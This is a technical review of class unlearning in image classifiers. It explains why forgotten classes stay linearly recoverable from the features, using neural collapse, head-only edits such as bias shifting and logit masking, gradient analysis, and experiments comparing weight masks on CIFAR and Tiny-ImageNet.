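# Residual class information in neural network features after class unlearning

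## Class unlearning and the two parts of a classifier

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without the expense of training a new one. In class unlearning, these data are all the examples of one or more classes. For example, an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object should afterwards behave as if it had been trained on only nine. Reasons for unlearning include privacy law, copyright, and the discovery that training data are mislabelled or harmful. Researchers usually test whether the model still outputs the class, and many methods pass this test completely.

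In one experiment in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and fine-tuned it with random wrong labels on the images of one class. Averaged over the ten possible choices of class, the unlearned model correctly labelled 0.00% of that class's test images and 92.93% of the others. The researchers then froze the network, replaced its final layer with a new linear one (a linear probe) and trained only that layer, using labelled images of all ten classes. The probe correctly labelled 92.49% of the test images from the supposedly forgotten class. The same procedure on the original model gave 94.02%.

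Not all of that 92.49% is left over from training on the class. Gao and colleagues also trained fresh networks on only the other nine classes, and probes on those networks still reached 77.35%, about 15 points lower. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports a larger gap, about 25 points, for a different method called selective synaptic dampening. Forget accuracy was 0.00%, but probe accuracy was 70.24%, compared with 45.14% for a network trained without the class. The baselines in the two studies differ by about 32 points even though both come from the same dataset and type of network, so a probe accuracy means little without the baseline from its own study.

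### Encoder and head

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns an input image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. The head turns h into one score per class, usually with a single linear layer:

scores = Wh + b

The matrix W has one row for each class and b has one number for each class, so the score of class k is w_k · h + b_k. The model outputs the class with the highest score. Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, in which h has 512 entries. A ten-class head then has 5,130 of the network's roughly eleven million parameters. Some networks have a deeper head, and *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) allows heads of one to three linear layers. "Features" means h, the input to the head, unless another layer is specified.

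A forget accuracy of zero means only that, for every test image of the class, some other class has a higher score. Either part of the network can cause this. The encoder may no longer produce vectors that distinguish the class, or it may produce much the same vectors as before while W and b no longer give the class the highest score. A linear probe helps to distinguish these cases because it replaces the old W and b with newly fitted ones.

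Yong and colleagues give a short proof that a network's scores cannot settle which case holds, even if they are identical to those of a network trained without the class. The proof starts with a network trained without the class and a nonzero vector z that W sends to zero, which always exists when h has more entries than there are classes. A second network has the same head, but its encoder adds z to the feature vector of every forget-class image and leaves all other feature vectors unchanged. Since W(h + z) + b = Wh + b, the two networks give the same scores on every image in the dataset. But if z is long enough, a linear probe on the second network's features can separate the forget class perfectly. Nobody would train this network in practice, so the proof shows only that outputs leave the question open, and experiments are needed to find out what real methods do to h.

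### The data and the three models

Unlearning splits the training set into forget data and retained data. In class unlearning, the forget data are all the training images of the forget class. A related task, selective or random-data forgetting, removes only some images of a class and keeps the rest. The two tasks have different targets, since a model should still recognise a class when most of its images are retained.

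Three image collections recur in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, in 100 classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, with 500 training and 50 validation images in each.

A single forget class has 1,000 test images in CIFAR-10 but only 50 in Tiny-ImageNet, where each image changes the accuracy by two percentage points. Gao and colleagues average their single-class results on Tiny-ImageNet over five choices of class, but each average is still based on only 250 images.

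Every experiment involves an original model, trained on all the data, and an unlearned model, made by applying an unlearning procedure to the original. Most also include a retrained model, trained from scratch on only the retained data. The retrained model is the usual reference because the forget data cannot have influenced its weights. Its forget accuracy is zero because none of its training images had the forgotten class's label.

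Retraining is slow, which is why the other methods exist. Jeon and colleagues needed about 155 minutes to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about three minutes to unlearn a class by random labelling. On ImageNet-1K, with 1.28 million training images, retraining took about 44 hours and random labelling took a little over three hours. Retraining also requires the retained data, which the model's owner may no longer have.

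*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) summarises two objections to using a retrained model as the reference. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can lead to nearly the same weights, so arriving at a retrained model's weights does not prove that unlearning took place. Second, retraining with other settings can lead to a different model, so a method may score lower for failing to match one particular run. Yong and colleagues partly address the second objection by retraining ten times with different random seeds and comparing the unlearned model with the whole spread of results.

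### What the standard checks measure

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class images that the model labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retained classes. Some papers report "unlearning accuracy" instead, which is 100% minus forget accuracy. A good result is a forget accuracy near zero and a retain accuracy close to that of the original or retrained model.

The third common check, membership inference, comes from privacy research and tests whether an attacker can tell that an example was in the training set. In the version that Jeon and colleagues use, a small classifier learns to distinguish retained training images from test images by the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which measures how undecided the model is. This classifier is then applied to the forget data, and the score is the percentage of images it classifies as training images. The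 target is the retrained model's score, which was 10.64% in their CIFAR-10 experiment. Random labelling scored 0.0% and SCRUB, a method described below, scored 19.73%. A score of zero is not ideal, because a model that responds unusually to the forgotten images can draw attention to them.

Kurmanji and colleagues set the attack up differently. They trained the attack's classifier to separate forget images from test images by the model's loss, so 50% accuracy is chance. In class unlearning on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the attack's accuracy was 71.10% on the original model, 52.20% after SCRUB and 49.33% on the retrained model. They also adapted a much stronger attack, which trains many "shadow" models and applies the unlearning method to them.

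All of these checks depend on the model's outputs. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) therefore treats membership inference as an output-level sanity check and bases its main analysis on whether the class can be recovered from the features. Gao and colleagues omit membership inference because they ask whether knowledge of a class can be retrieved, and knowing whether a given photograph was in the training set does not answer that question.

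### The standard methods

The methods that come up most often in this literature work as follows.

- Random labelling fine-tunes the original model on the forget images with labels drawn at random, typically from the retained classes.
- NegGrad+ fine-tunes on both sets of data, lowering the loss on the retained data and raising it on the forget data by reversing the gradient.
- SalUn applies random labelling only to the weights that a gradient-based mask marks as most important for the forget data.
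- SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's output probabilities on retained images and to diverge from them on forget images, in alternating rounds.
- UNSIR generates noise that maximises the loss for the forget class, trains the model on this noise mixed with some retained images, and then repairs the damage with retained images alone.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget data than to the training data as a whole.
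- Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a deliberately incompetent network on the forget images and the original model on the retained ones.
- EU-k and CF-k freeze everything except the last k layers and use the retained data either to train those layers from scratch (EU-k) or to fine-tune them (CF-k).

Kurmanji and colleagues introduced SCRUB and also proposed NegGrad+ as a stronger baseline than gradient ascent alone. *SalUn* (2023) tested its mask with four existing methods and chose random labelling because that combination performed best.

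All of these methods except EU-k and CF-k can change the encoder as well as the head, but none includes a term that refers to h. For example, SCRUB's forgetting term, as given in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025), is a divergence between two sets of predictions. Researchers also tend to use output accuracy to decide when to stop unlearning and which settings to use. SCRUB stops once the error on the forget data has risen without harm to the retained data, and Jeon and colleagues tuned the competing methods in their comparison by accuracy on the forget data and the test set.

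### An older and stricter definition

The field began with the more demanding idea that unlearning should remove a class's information from the system. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019, published 2020), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto describe a system for recognising handwritten digits whose operator deletes the output for the digit 9. The system then labels every image of a 9 as some other digit, but they point out that it may still contain information about 9s and merely suppress it in the output.

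Their definition therefore concerns anything that someone holding the weights could compute from them. They call such a computation a readout function, f. Let S be the unlearning procedure and w the trained weights. Unlearning is perfect with respect to f if there is some other procedure S₀, which makes no use of the forget data, such that

KL( P(f(S(w)) | all data) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | retained data) ) = 0

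KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The randomness comes from training and from the unlearning procedure. The condition means that f has the same distribution of results whether or not the forget data were ever in the training set. Since nobody knows which readout an attacker will choose, Golatkar and colleagues try to make the distributions of the weights themselves agree, which covers every f. Replacing all the weights with a constant would satisfy the condition but ruin the model, so they minimise the divergence together with the loss on the retained data.

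The definition allows some facts about the forget data to remain knowable. Someone with a collection of face photographs, for example, can guess that the deleted ones also showed two eyes. Unlearning has to remove only the information that the weights supply beyond what the retained data would have given. Training a linear probe on the features and recording its accuracy is a readout in this sense, although Golatkar and colleagues did not try it. After perfect unlearning, the probe would be as accurate as it is on a network trained without the class, and that accuracy need not be low.

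Their experiments already gave reason to doubt output accuracy as a test of unlearning. One baseline, "Hiding", deleted the forget class's row from the final layer. On CIFAR-10, its error rates were almost identical to those of retraining: both had 100% error on the forget data and 0% on the retained data, and on the test set Hiding had 21.0% and retraining 21.1%. In a follow-up paper a few months later, *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) moved their attention from the weights to the outputs, because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. They still wrote that hiding a class output "is not proper forgetting as the model still contains information".

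In practice, researchers came to judge unlearning by a model's outputs, partly for good reasons. Guarantees about the weights are hard to obtain for deep networks, which have millions of parameters and irregular loss surfaces. Jeon and colleagues describe how researchers turned to heuristic methods and accepted similar outputs ("weak unlearning") as a substitute for a model indistinguishable from a retrained one ("strong unlearning"). Outputs also matter most for some purposes. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application, and that someone removing a biased or outdated label may want the highest possible error on it and care little about traces elsewhere in the network. But researchers came to treat the same accuracy figures as evidence of successful unlearning in general. Yong and colleagues cite ten earlier papers when they call low forget accuracy,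 low membership inference and high retain accuracy the field's default signal of success.

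## How a change to the final layer alone hides a class

Unlearning can bring forget accuracy to zero without changing the encoder. This is easy because of how a well-trained classifier arranges its features.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers of three designs, including ResNets, on seven datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training the networks long after nearly every training image had the right label, while the loss went on falling towards zero. In this late phase they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

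1. The feature vectors of each class drew together until almost all of them sat at the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of all the means, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, as far apart as such an arrangement allows. Mathematicians call this shape a simplex equiangular tight frame.
3. The head's weight vector for each class came to point in the same direction as the mean of that class.
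4. The head's decisions came to match a simpler rule, which picks the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

The angle follows from the symmetry. If C vectors of length 1 sum to zero and every pair has the same inner product c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. This must be zero, so c = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, c is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees. The cosines that Papyan and colleagues measured converged to −1/(C − 1).

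Real networks only approach full collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is gradual and starts before the training error reaches zero. Collapse is also defined on training images, and test images may lie farther from their class means. Gao and colleagues applied the nearest-mean rule to test images as well. On their original CIFAR-10 models, the rule correctly classified 94.00% of the images from retained classes, compared with 93.98% for the networks' own heads. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 64.65% and 65.27%. So the fourth property holds quite well for these networks even on new images.

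### A ten-class example

Suppose a ten-class network has collapsed completely. Its class means μ_1 to μ_10 have length 1, each pair has inner product −1/9, the head's weight vector for each class equals the class mean (w_k = μ_k), and all biases are zero. Every image of class k then has the feature vector μ_k. The head gives that image a score of 1 for class k and −1/9 for each of the other nine classes, a margin of 10/9.

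One way to hide the forget class f is to reverse its weight vector, replacing w_f = μ_f with −μ_f. An image from class f then scores −1 on its own class and still −1/9 on each of the others, so the network predicts a retained class. In this idealised network all nine retained classes tie, but in a real one small differences between their scores would decide the prediction. An image from a retained class still scores 1 on its own class. Its score on class f rises from −1/9 to 1/9, which is far too low to change the prediction.

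Lowering the bias b_f also hides class f. If the bias falls by s, an image from class f scores 1 − s on its own class, which is below −1/9 when s exceeds 10/9. The change lowers the class f scores of images from retained classes and leaves their other scores the same, so none of their predicted labels change.

Either edit reduces forget accuracy to zero without changing retain accuracy or any feature vector. The features of all class f images are still at μ_f, as far from the other nine means as before, and restoring the old weight vector or bias recovers the original classifier.

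### Gradient ascent when only the head can move

Researchers do not normally reverse weight vectors by hand, but Gao and colleagues proved that a common kind of unlearning leads to almost the same head. They considered gradient ascent on the forget class combined with ordinary training on the retained classes. The quantity to minimise is the average cross-entropy loss on the retained classes, minus the loss on the forget class, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The proof assumes that the original network has collapsed, that its class means form the simplex described above and stay fixed during unlearning, and that the head has no bias terms. The weights after unlearning then satisfy

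w_f = −(1 − γ) μ_f

w_i ∝ α μ_i + β μ_f for every retained class i

where α, β and γ all lie between 0 and 1. The forget class's weight vector points directly away from its own mean. Each retained class's vector leans towards that mean, and so the retained classes share the forgotten images among themselves.

The proof sets the gradient of this objective to zero. The ascent term pushes w_f in the direction of −μ_f. It also adds a positive multiple of μ_f to every retained class's vector, because lowering the probability of one class means raising the others. The remaining terms involve sums over the other class means, which reduce to multiples of μ_i and μ_f because all ten means sum to zero.

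A corollary is that forget accuracy on the training images is zero if the model predicts the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the feature vector. The feature vector of a forget-class image is at 180 degrees to w_f, the largest possible angle, so the model cannot predict class f.

The corollary gives no such guarantee for the retained classes. With ten classes and a proportionality constant of 1, an image from a retained class scores α − β/9 on its own class and (1 − γ)/9 on the forget class. It therefore keeps its label under ordinary scoring only if α is large enough. The evidence that accuracy on the retained classes is preserved comes from experiments.

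Gao and colleagues also looked for this mismatch in networks where unlearning could change every layer. For each class, they measured the distance between the directions of its weight vector and its mean, which is 0 when the directions agree and 2 when they are opposite. In single-class unlearning on CIFAR-10, the distance grew markedly for the forget class and stayed much the same for the retained classes. They call this feature-classifier misalignment and consider it the main reason forget accuracy falls to zero while the features still separate the class.

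### Unlearning with the encoder frozen

If unlearning methods work mainly by changing the head, they should still succeed on the usual measures with the encoder frozen. Gao and colleagues tested this by running each method twice, once on the whole network and once on the final layer only. The table gives retain accuracy followed by forget accuracy, in per cent. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over all ten choices of forget class, and the CIFAR-100 figures over five sets of ten classes.

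| Method | CIFAR-10, one class: whole network | CIFAR-10, one class: head only | CIFAR-100, ten classes: whole network | CIFAR-100, ten classes: head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 94.26 / 47.67 | 93.20 / 0.00 | 74.53 / 64.96 | 73.51 / 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 / 0.00 | 93.08 / 0.00 | 70.80 / 0.28 | 66.85 / 0.00 |
| Random labelling | 92.93 / 0.00 | 93.39 / 0.00 | 72.19 / 0.00 | 74.09 / 2.32 |
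| SalUn | 93.19 / 0.00 | 93.38 / 0.00 | 72.92 / 0.06 | 73.98 / 4.18 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 / 0.00 | 93.12 / 0.00 | 74.56 / 0.32 | 74.01 / 0.00 |
| UNSIR | 91.84 / 0.48 | 94.48 / 0.00 | 73.58 / 14.58 | 74.27 / 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, every head-only version in the table reached a forget accuracy of zero. Retain accuracy was also slightly higher than with whole-network training, except for plain fine-tuning. Many of these gains are smaller than the variation between forget classes, so it is safer to conclude only that freezing the encoder did no harm.

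The results for ten classes of CIFAR-100 are less uniform. When only the head could change, random labelling and SalUn left a forget accuracy of a few per cent, and NegGrad+ lost about four points of retain accuracy. But UNSIR did much better with the head alone. Another method, not in the table, uses singular value decomposition to find and suppress directions specific to the forget classes. It failed both ways, leaving a forget accuracy of 55.56% when applied to the whole network and 50.56% when applied to the head.

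The head-only runs leave the original model's features unchanged, so these still contain all the class information they had before. Yet forget and retain accuracy are about the same as after whole-network unlearning.

### Head distillation

Jeon and colleagues made a similar point with a method designed for the purpose, which they call head distillation. They start with a copy of the original model, freeze its encoder and train only the head. The head learns to imitate the original model's output probabilities after one change: the score of the forget class, also called its logit, becomes minus infinity. This is known as logit masking. If p(y) is the original probability of class y, the targets are

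p̃(f) = 0, and p̃(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(f)) for every retained class y

The target gives the forget class no probability and keeps the other classes in the same proportions to one another. Suppose automobile is the forget class, and the original model gives a photograph of a car a probability of 0.90 for automobile, 0.06 for truck and 0.04 for all other classes together. The target for that photograph is then 0 for automobile, 0.60 for truck and 0.40 for the others.

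Training used a ResNet-18 with a single linear layer as its head and the full CIFAR-10 training set, including the forget images. It took 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times less than the competing methods. Jeon and colleagues compared head distillation with five of these methods: fine-tuning on the retained data, random labelling, gradient ascent, SalUn and a method that makes the weights sparse. All six methods, including head distillation, brought forget accuracy to zero. Head distillation's membership inference score was the closest to the retrained model's, and its output probabilities were the second closest, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its test accuracy was comparable to the other methods'.

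Membership inference and output divergence are supposed to detect superficial unlearning, but a method that leaves every feature unchanged did better on them than most methods that can change the encoder. This is a more serious problem for output tests than zero forget accuracy alone.

Changing one number can produce the same target outputs without training. Subtracting a very large number from b_f reduces the forget class's probability to effectively zero, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then rescales the others in the proportions given above. Head distillation takes 6.2 seconds to approximate these outputs.

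### The bias shortcut

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tested this one-number change on trained networks. Their procedure, BiasShift, subtracts a constant from the forget class's bias and changes nothing else. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a shift of 15 lowered forget accuracy from 93.20% to 0.00%. Retain accuracy rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the network could no longer mistake images of retained classes for the forget class. BiasShift also brought forget accuracy to zero on CIFAR-100, with a shift of 25, and on Tiny-ImageNet, with a shift of 10, while retain accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points on each. Zheng and colleagues present BiasShift as a warning about the usual measures and do not recommend it as a way to unlearn.

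Ordinary training can produce a milder version of the same edit. Cross-entropy loss on an image with label y is −log p(y), and its derivative with respect to the bias b_k is

p(k) − 1 if k = y, and p(k) otherwise

Gradient descent moves each bias against its derivative, so every training image raises the bias of its own class and lowers the biases of all other classes. For a class in the data, the two effects balance when the model's average probability for the class equals the class's share of the images. If a class is absent from the data, every image lowers its bias. Its probability is never exactly zero, so its bias keeps falling, though by smaller and smaller steps.

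The derivative for the weight vector w_k is the derivative for the bias multiplied by the feature vector, so the effect of updating w_k on the class's score varies from image to image. Updating the bias lowers the missing class's score equally on every input, so Zheng and colleagues regard it as the more direct way to hide the class. They note that the calculation applies to plain gradient descent, and that momentum, weight decay and batch composition can alter how the parameters change in practice.

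They observed the predicted pattern on CIFAR-10 after removing three classes. Both fine-tuning the original model on the retained images and retraining from scratch left the biases of the missing classes far below the others. The same downward pressure on the biases would help explain the first row of the table above, where fine-tuning the head on retained data alone was enough to reduce forget accuracy to zero.

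A low bias for the forgotten class does not show that an unlearning method has taken a shortcut, because retraining lowers the bias too. The bias is unusually low both in a retrained model, whose encoder has never trained on the class, and after BiasShift, where the encoder has trained on all of its images. The low bias does, however, show anyone who can inspect the head which class is missing. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a privacy leak and propose two methods that keep the biases closer together. One penalises the forgotten class's bias if it drops below a set floor. The other trains briefly on the forget images with the gradient for that bias reversed, then repairs the network using retained images. Both methods may make it harder to tell which class is gone, but they freeze the encoder, so the features remain those of the original model and a new head could still recognise the class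 from them.

### Where the forgotten images go

The output tests described so far may be too crude, and a finer test could check which wrong labels a model gives to images of the missing class. A retrained model's wrong labels are not random. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) found that a CIFAR-10 model trained without automobiles labelled most of them as trucks. If an unlearned model spreads automobiles differently over the nine remaining classes, this test can distinguish it from a retrained model, even if its forget accuracy is zero.

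The class membership inference attack is a test based on this. It first finds the retained class to which retrained models assign the most images of the forget class, such as truck for automobile. A small classifier then learns to tell test images of trucks from test images of the other retained classes, using only the examined model's score for truck. The test applies this classifier to the automobile images and records the percentage it classifies as trucks. For a good unlearned model, this percentage should match that of a retrained model.

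The figure was 90.10% for retrained ResNet-18 models. Fine-tuning on the retained data came fairly close at 76.65%, but random labelling scored 35.18%, SCRUB 9.74% and SalUn 6.51%. Random labelling does badly because it trains the network to give automobiles many different labels, while retraining gives most of them the same label. The test also works for an attacker who has no access to the original training data. When the attacker trained a single comparison model on a separate half of CIFAR-10, the scores were 83.1% for retraining, 9.4% for SCRUB and 2.11% for SalUn.

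Logit masking does poorly on this test as well. Masking keeps the original proportions between the retained classes, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that a retrained model favours the most similar classes much more strongly. They therefore multiply each masked probability by a factor that grows with the similarity between that class and the forget class, and rescale the results to sum to 1:

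q(y) ∝ p̃(y) · exp(t · s_y)

Here s_y is the similarity computed from the two classes' weight vectors in the original head, and t sets the strength of the adjustment. The method, tilted reweighting, fine-tunes the network towards q on the forget images and towards the true labels on the retained images.

With t = 0, the target is the same as in head distillation. A network trained this way to forget automobiles scored 47.2%, compared with 90.1% for retraining, although it nearly matched the retrained model on an ordinary membership inference test (99.94 against 100, where higher is better). These runs did not test head distillation directly, because the encoder was not frozen, but they suggest that head distillation would fail too. The score rose to 82.1% with t = 10 and 98.6% with t = 20, but at t = 20 retain accuracy fell from about 94% to 77.67%.

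Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, tilted reweighting with t = 10 scored 95.82%, close to the 95.27% for retraining. A stronger attack that uses several comparison models could still distinguish its outputs from a retrained model's with 71.12% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The same attack was 97.50% accurate against SalUn.

Output tests can therefore improve a good deal, and the better ones expose some edits that forget accuracy misses. But a head can also be built to pass the new test. In the ten-class example, consider the quantity

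g(h) = (9 μ_f · h + 1) / 10

The function g(h) equals 1 for images of the forget class and 0 for images of every other class. For any ten numbers v_1 to v_10, we can add v_k · g(h) to the score of each class k. This leaves the encoder unchanged, and the head is still an ordinary linear layer, because we only add (9/10) v_k μ_f to each weight vector and v_k/10 to each bias. Images of retained classes keep all their scores. We can choose the ten numbers to give images of the forget class any scores we want, such as the average scores that a retrained model gives to automobiles, with truck scoring highest.

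In the fully collapsed network, this matches only the retrained model's average scores, because all images of a class share one feature vector, while a retrained model scores each automobile a little differently. A test that examines individual images could still detect the difference. Such a test could not distinguish the two networks that Yong and colleagues constructed, because their scores agree on every image in the dataset and only their features differ. Head-only unlearning leaves the encoder unchanged, so a linear probe on the features will be exactly as accurate as it was before unlearning.

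## Why unlearning updates leave the class separable even when the whole network is trained

Random labelling, SalUn and SCRUB usually train the encoder as well as the head, yet a probe can often still identify the forgotten class afterwards. This is largely because their losses depend on the features only through the model's scores, so once the scores are right, the arrangement of the features no longer matters.

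### The gradient that reaches the features

Take one training image with feature vector h, scores z = Wh + b and output probabilities p = softmax(z). Let q be the target probabilities. For an ordinary label y, q is 1 for class y and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σ_k q_k log p_k = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k q_k z_k

Its derivative with respect to the score z_k is p_k − q_k. A small change δ in the features changes the scores by Wδ, so the chain rule gives

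∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − q) = Σ_k (p_k − q_k) w_k

Gradient descent moves h towards the weight vectors of classes whose probability is too low and away from those whose probability is too high. The gradient for the encoder's weights θ is Jᵀ Wᵀ(p − q), where J contains the derivatives of h with respect to θ. The encoder therefore learns from an image only through the error p − q.

The loss can push the features in only a limited set of directions. Its gradient with respect to the features is a combination of the head's weight vectors, and because the entries of p − q sum to zero, the gradient lies in a space of at most nine dimensions for a ten-class head. With 512 features, at least 503 dimensions remain in which a difference between classes has no effect on the loss.

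The gradient is also zero whenever p = q, regardless of h. If the model already gives the target probabilities for an image, the loss has no further effect on that image's features, even if they still cluster tightly with those of the rest of the forget class.

Theorists of neural collapse often treat h as a variable that training can move freely. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this simplification in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* to study how the features and head evolve together under gradient descent. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) justifies the simplification on the grounds that modern networks have enough parameters to approximate any continuous function.

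The simplification ignores that all images share one encoder. A step that corrects the prediction for one image also moves the features of others, and the actual movement can leave the nine-dimensional space. So the formula shows which changes reduce the loss, but not exactly where the features end up. Even without the simplification, if p = q for every image, the gradient of the loss is also zero for every encoder weight.

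### How a cluster can move and stay separable

The fully collapsed ten-class network from the previous section illustrates this for a whole class. We multiply all the head's weights by 20, so that w_k = 20μ_k, to make the network's outputs as confident as a trained network's. We assume that unlearning relabels every image of the forget class f as some retained class g, and that the head stays fixed.

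At the start, p_f is almost 1 and the gradient is close to 20(μ_f − μ_g). Descent moves the entire cluster from μ_f towards μ_g in almost a straight line. Halfway along, the two classes have equal scores. Three-quarters of the way along, g's score is higher by 20 × 5/9, or about 11, and the model gives class g a probability above 99.99%. The loss and its gradient are now almost zero, so the cluster barely moves any farther. Forget accuracy is zero, but the cluster is still a quarter of the original distance away from μ_g.

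A linear probe can separate this cluster from the others perfectly. Picking the nearest class mean m_k is a linear rule, because |h|² is the same for every class and comparing the squared distances |h − m_k|² therefore amounts to comparing 2m_k · h − |m_k|². A linear probe can thus classify any ten collapsed clusters as long as no two are at the same point. In a real network the clusters have some width, and the probe's accuracy depends on how far apart they are relative to that width.

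When the head is also trained, the features need to change even less. Each image changes w_f in proportion to its own h. Since all forget-class images have nearly the same h, their effects add up, and the head can correct the outputs quickly. The error p − q in the encoder's gradient then shrinks too.

Random labels, unlike a single substitute label, pull images of the same class in different directions. If the network had time to memorise which image received which label, this could spread the cluster out. A network that has not memorised them can do no better than give each of the nine retained classes a probability of 1/9, and at that point the gradients average out to zero. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) solves a small two-class model in which random-label training stops this way, once the features' contributions to the output cancel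 but while the features are still present.

### Gradient ascent has no target to reach

Gradient ascent behaves differently. As *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out, random labelling aims at random guessing, whereas ascent encourages misclassification. Ascent on the loss for the true label moves the features in the direction

Σ_{k≠f} p_k w_k − (1 − p_f) w_f

The gradient used in ascent is nearly zero while the model is confident of class f, and it grows as p_f falls. It has no target at which it vanishes, so only the loss on the retained data, a short training run or a cap on the gradient's size limits the ascent. We therefore expect ascent to disturb the features more than random labelling does.

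The CIFAR-10 results of Gao and colleagues fit this expectation. They ran NegGrad+, which uses ascent, for the same three epochs and at the same learning rate as random labelling. Probe accuracy on the forget class was 67.09% after NegGrad+ and 92.49% after random labelling. SCRUB, which also pushes the model's outputs away from a reference without giving them a target, fell between them at 74.79%. When Gao and colleagues removed ten classes from CIFAR-100, probe accuracy was 62.32% after NegGrad+ and 72.08% after random labelling. But for a single class of Tiny-ImageNet it was 58.00% after both methods, so ascent does not always lower probe accuracy more than random labelling does. Even when it does, it works by pushing the features away from where they were, and no part of the objective measures whether the class has become harder to separate.

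### The learning curve

Gao and colleagues also measured the features while using random labelling to remove the airplane class from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The model's own accuracy on airplanes dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, but the accuracy of the probe and of the nearest-mean rule stayed almost unchanged throughout the run.

This matches the order the derivation predicts, in which the outputs change first and the features are then under little pressure to change. But the unlearning run lasted only three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, while the original model had trained for up to 300 epochs from a starting rate at least a hundred times higher. We cannot tell from the curve whether the gradient had faded or was too weak to reshape the encoder in so few epochs.

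### Does it matter which weights change?

One possible remedy is to aim the update at the weights that matter most for the forget class. This is the idea behind SalUn, and Habbati, Merlo and colleagues tested it in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (July 2026). They ran the same unlearning procedure on a ResNet-18 under four conditions, which differed only in the weights that could change:

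- SalUn's mask selects the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget data.
- A random mask selects the same number of weights by chance.
- A Fisher mask selects the half with the largest average squared gradient, a measure of importance similar to the one in selective synaptic dampening.
- With no mask, every weight can change.

All four conditions started from the same trained model and used the same loss, learning rate and ten epochs of training. The researchers tested ten forget classes on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random seeds per class. To show that the conditions gave the same result, they used equivalence tests, because finding no significant difference would not be enough. These tests check whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a margin chosen in advance, here 5 percentage points.

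Forget accuracy fell to 0.0% in every condition. To test whether class information remained in the features, the researchers measured prototype recovery, which averages the features of five forget-class images and tests whether other images of the class lie closest to that average. On CIFAR-10, recovery was 93.2% with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask, 93.4% with the Fisher mask and 93.6% with no mask. These four unlearning conditions were statistically equivalent. Recovery was 41.5% for retrained models and 25.5% for an untrained network.

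On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery varied too much between classes to settle most of the comparisons. The researchers estimated that they would need about 40 classes instead of ten. Linear probe accuracy varied less, and by that measure all four conditions were equivalent on both datasets, with differences of at most 0.6 points. The 5-point equivalence margin is wide for probes, whose accuracy after unlearning was only about 5 or 6 points above that of retrained models. But the differences between masks were much smaller than 5 points, so the conclusion does not depend on using such a wide margin.

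The forget class also remained a compact group after unlearning. Its silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a class is tightly grouped and far from the others, averaged 0.66 in the original CIFAR-10 models. The average was between 0.61 and 0.68 after unlearning, depending on the mask, and −0.09 after retraining. The features still changed from those of the original model. Measured by CKA, which compares how similar two networks' features are, the change was small in the first three of ResNet-18's four main blocks but substantial in the last. This is close to the idealised example, in which a cluster moves without breaking up.

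Habbati and colleagues describe the labels as random, but their table of wrong predictions gives reason to doubt this. The wrong predictions for every CIFAR-10 class fall mainly on the next class in the dataset's list (airplane to automobile, automobile to bird, and so on, with truck going back to airplane). With no mask, the same is true of nine of the ten CIFAR-100 classes. The researchers attribute the pattern to the geometry of the features, but code that replaced each label with the next one would also produce it. If the code did this, the comparison between masks would still be fair, since all the conditions shared the same labels. But it would test relabelling with one fixed class, which is less likely to scatter a cluster than random labels are.

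### Gradient energy and mask overlap

Habbati and colleagues proposed that the masks made no difference because the gradient was already concentrated in the late layers. Before any unlearning, they measured each layer's share of the gradient's squared length. For the forget-data gradient, the last two blocks and the head together accounted for about 92% on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. For the gradient that unlearning follows, which is computed with the substitute labels, the shares were about 99% and 89%. Gradients on the retained data were similarly concentrated (95% and 79%), so the concentration is not specific to forgetting.

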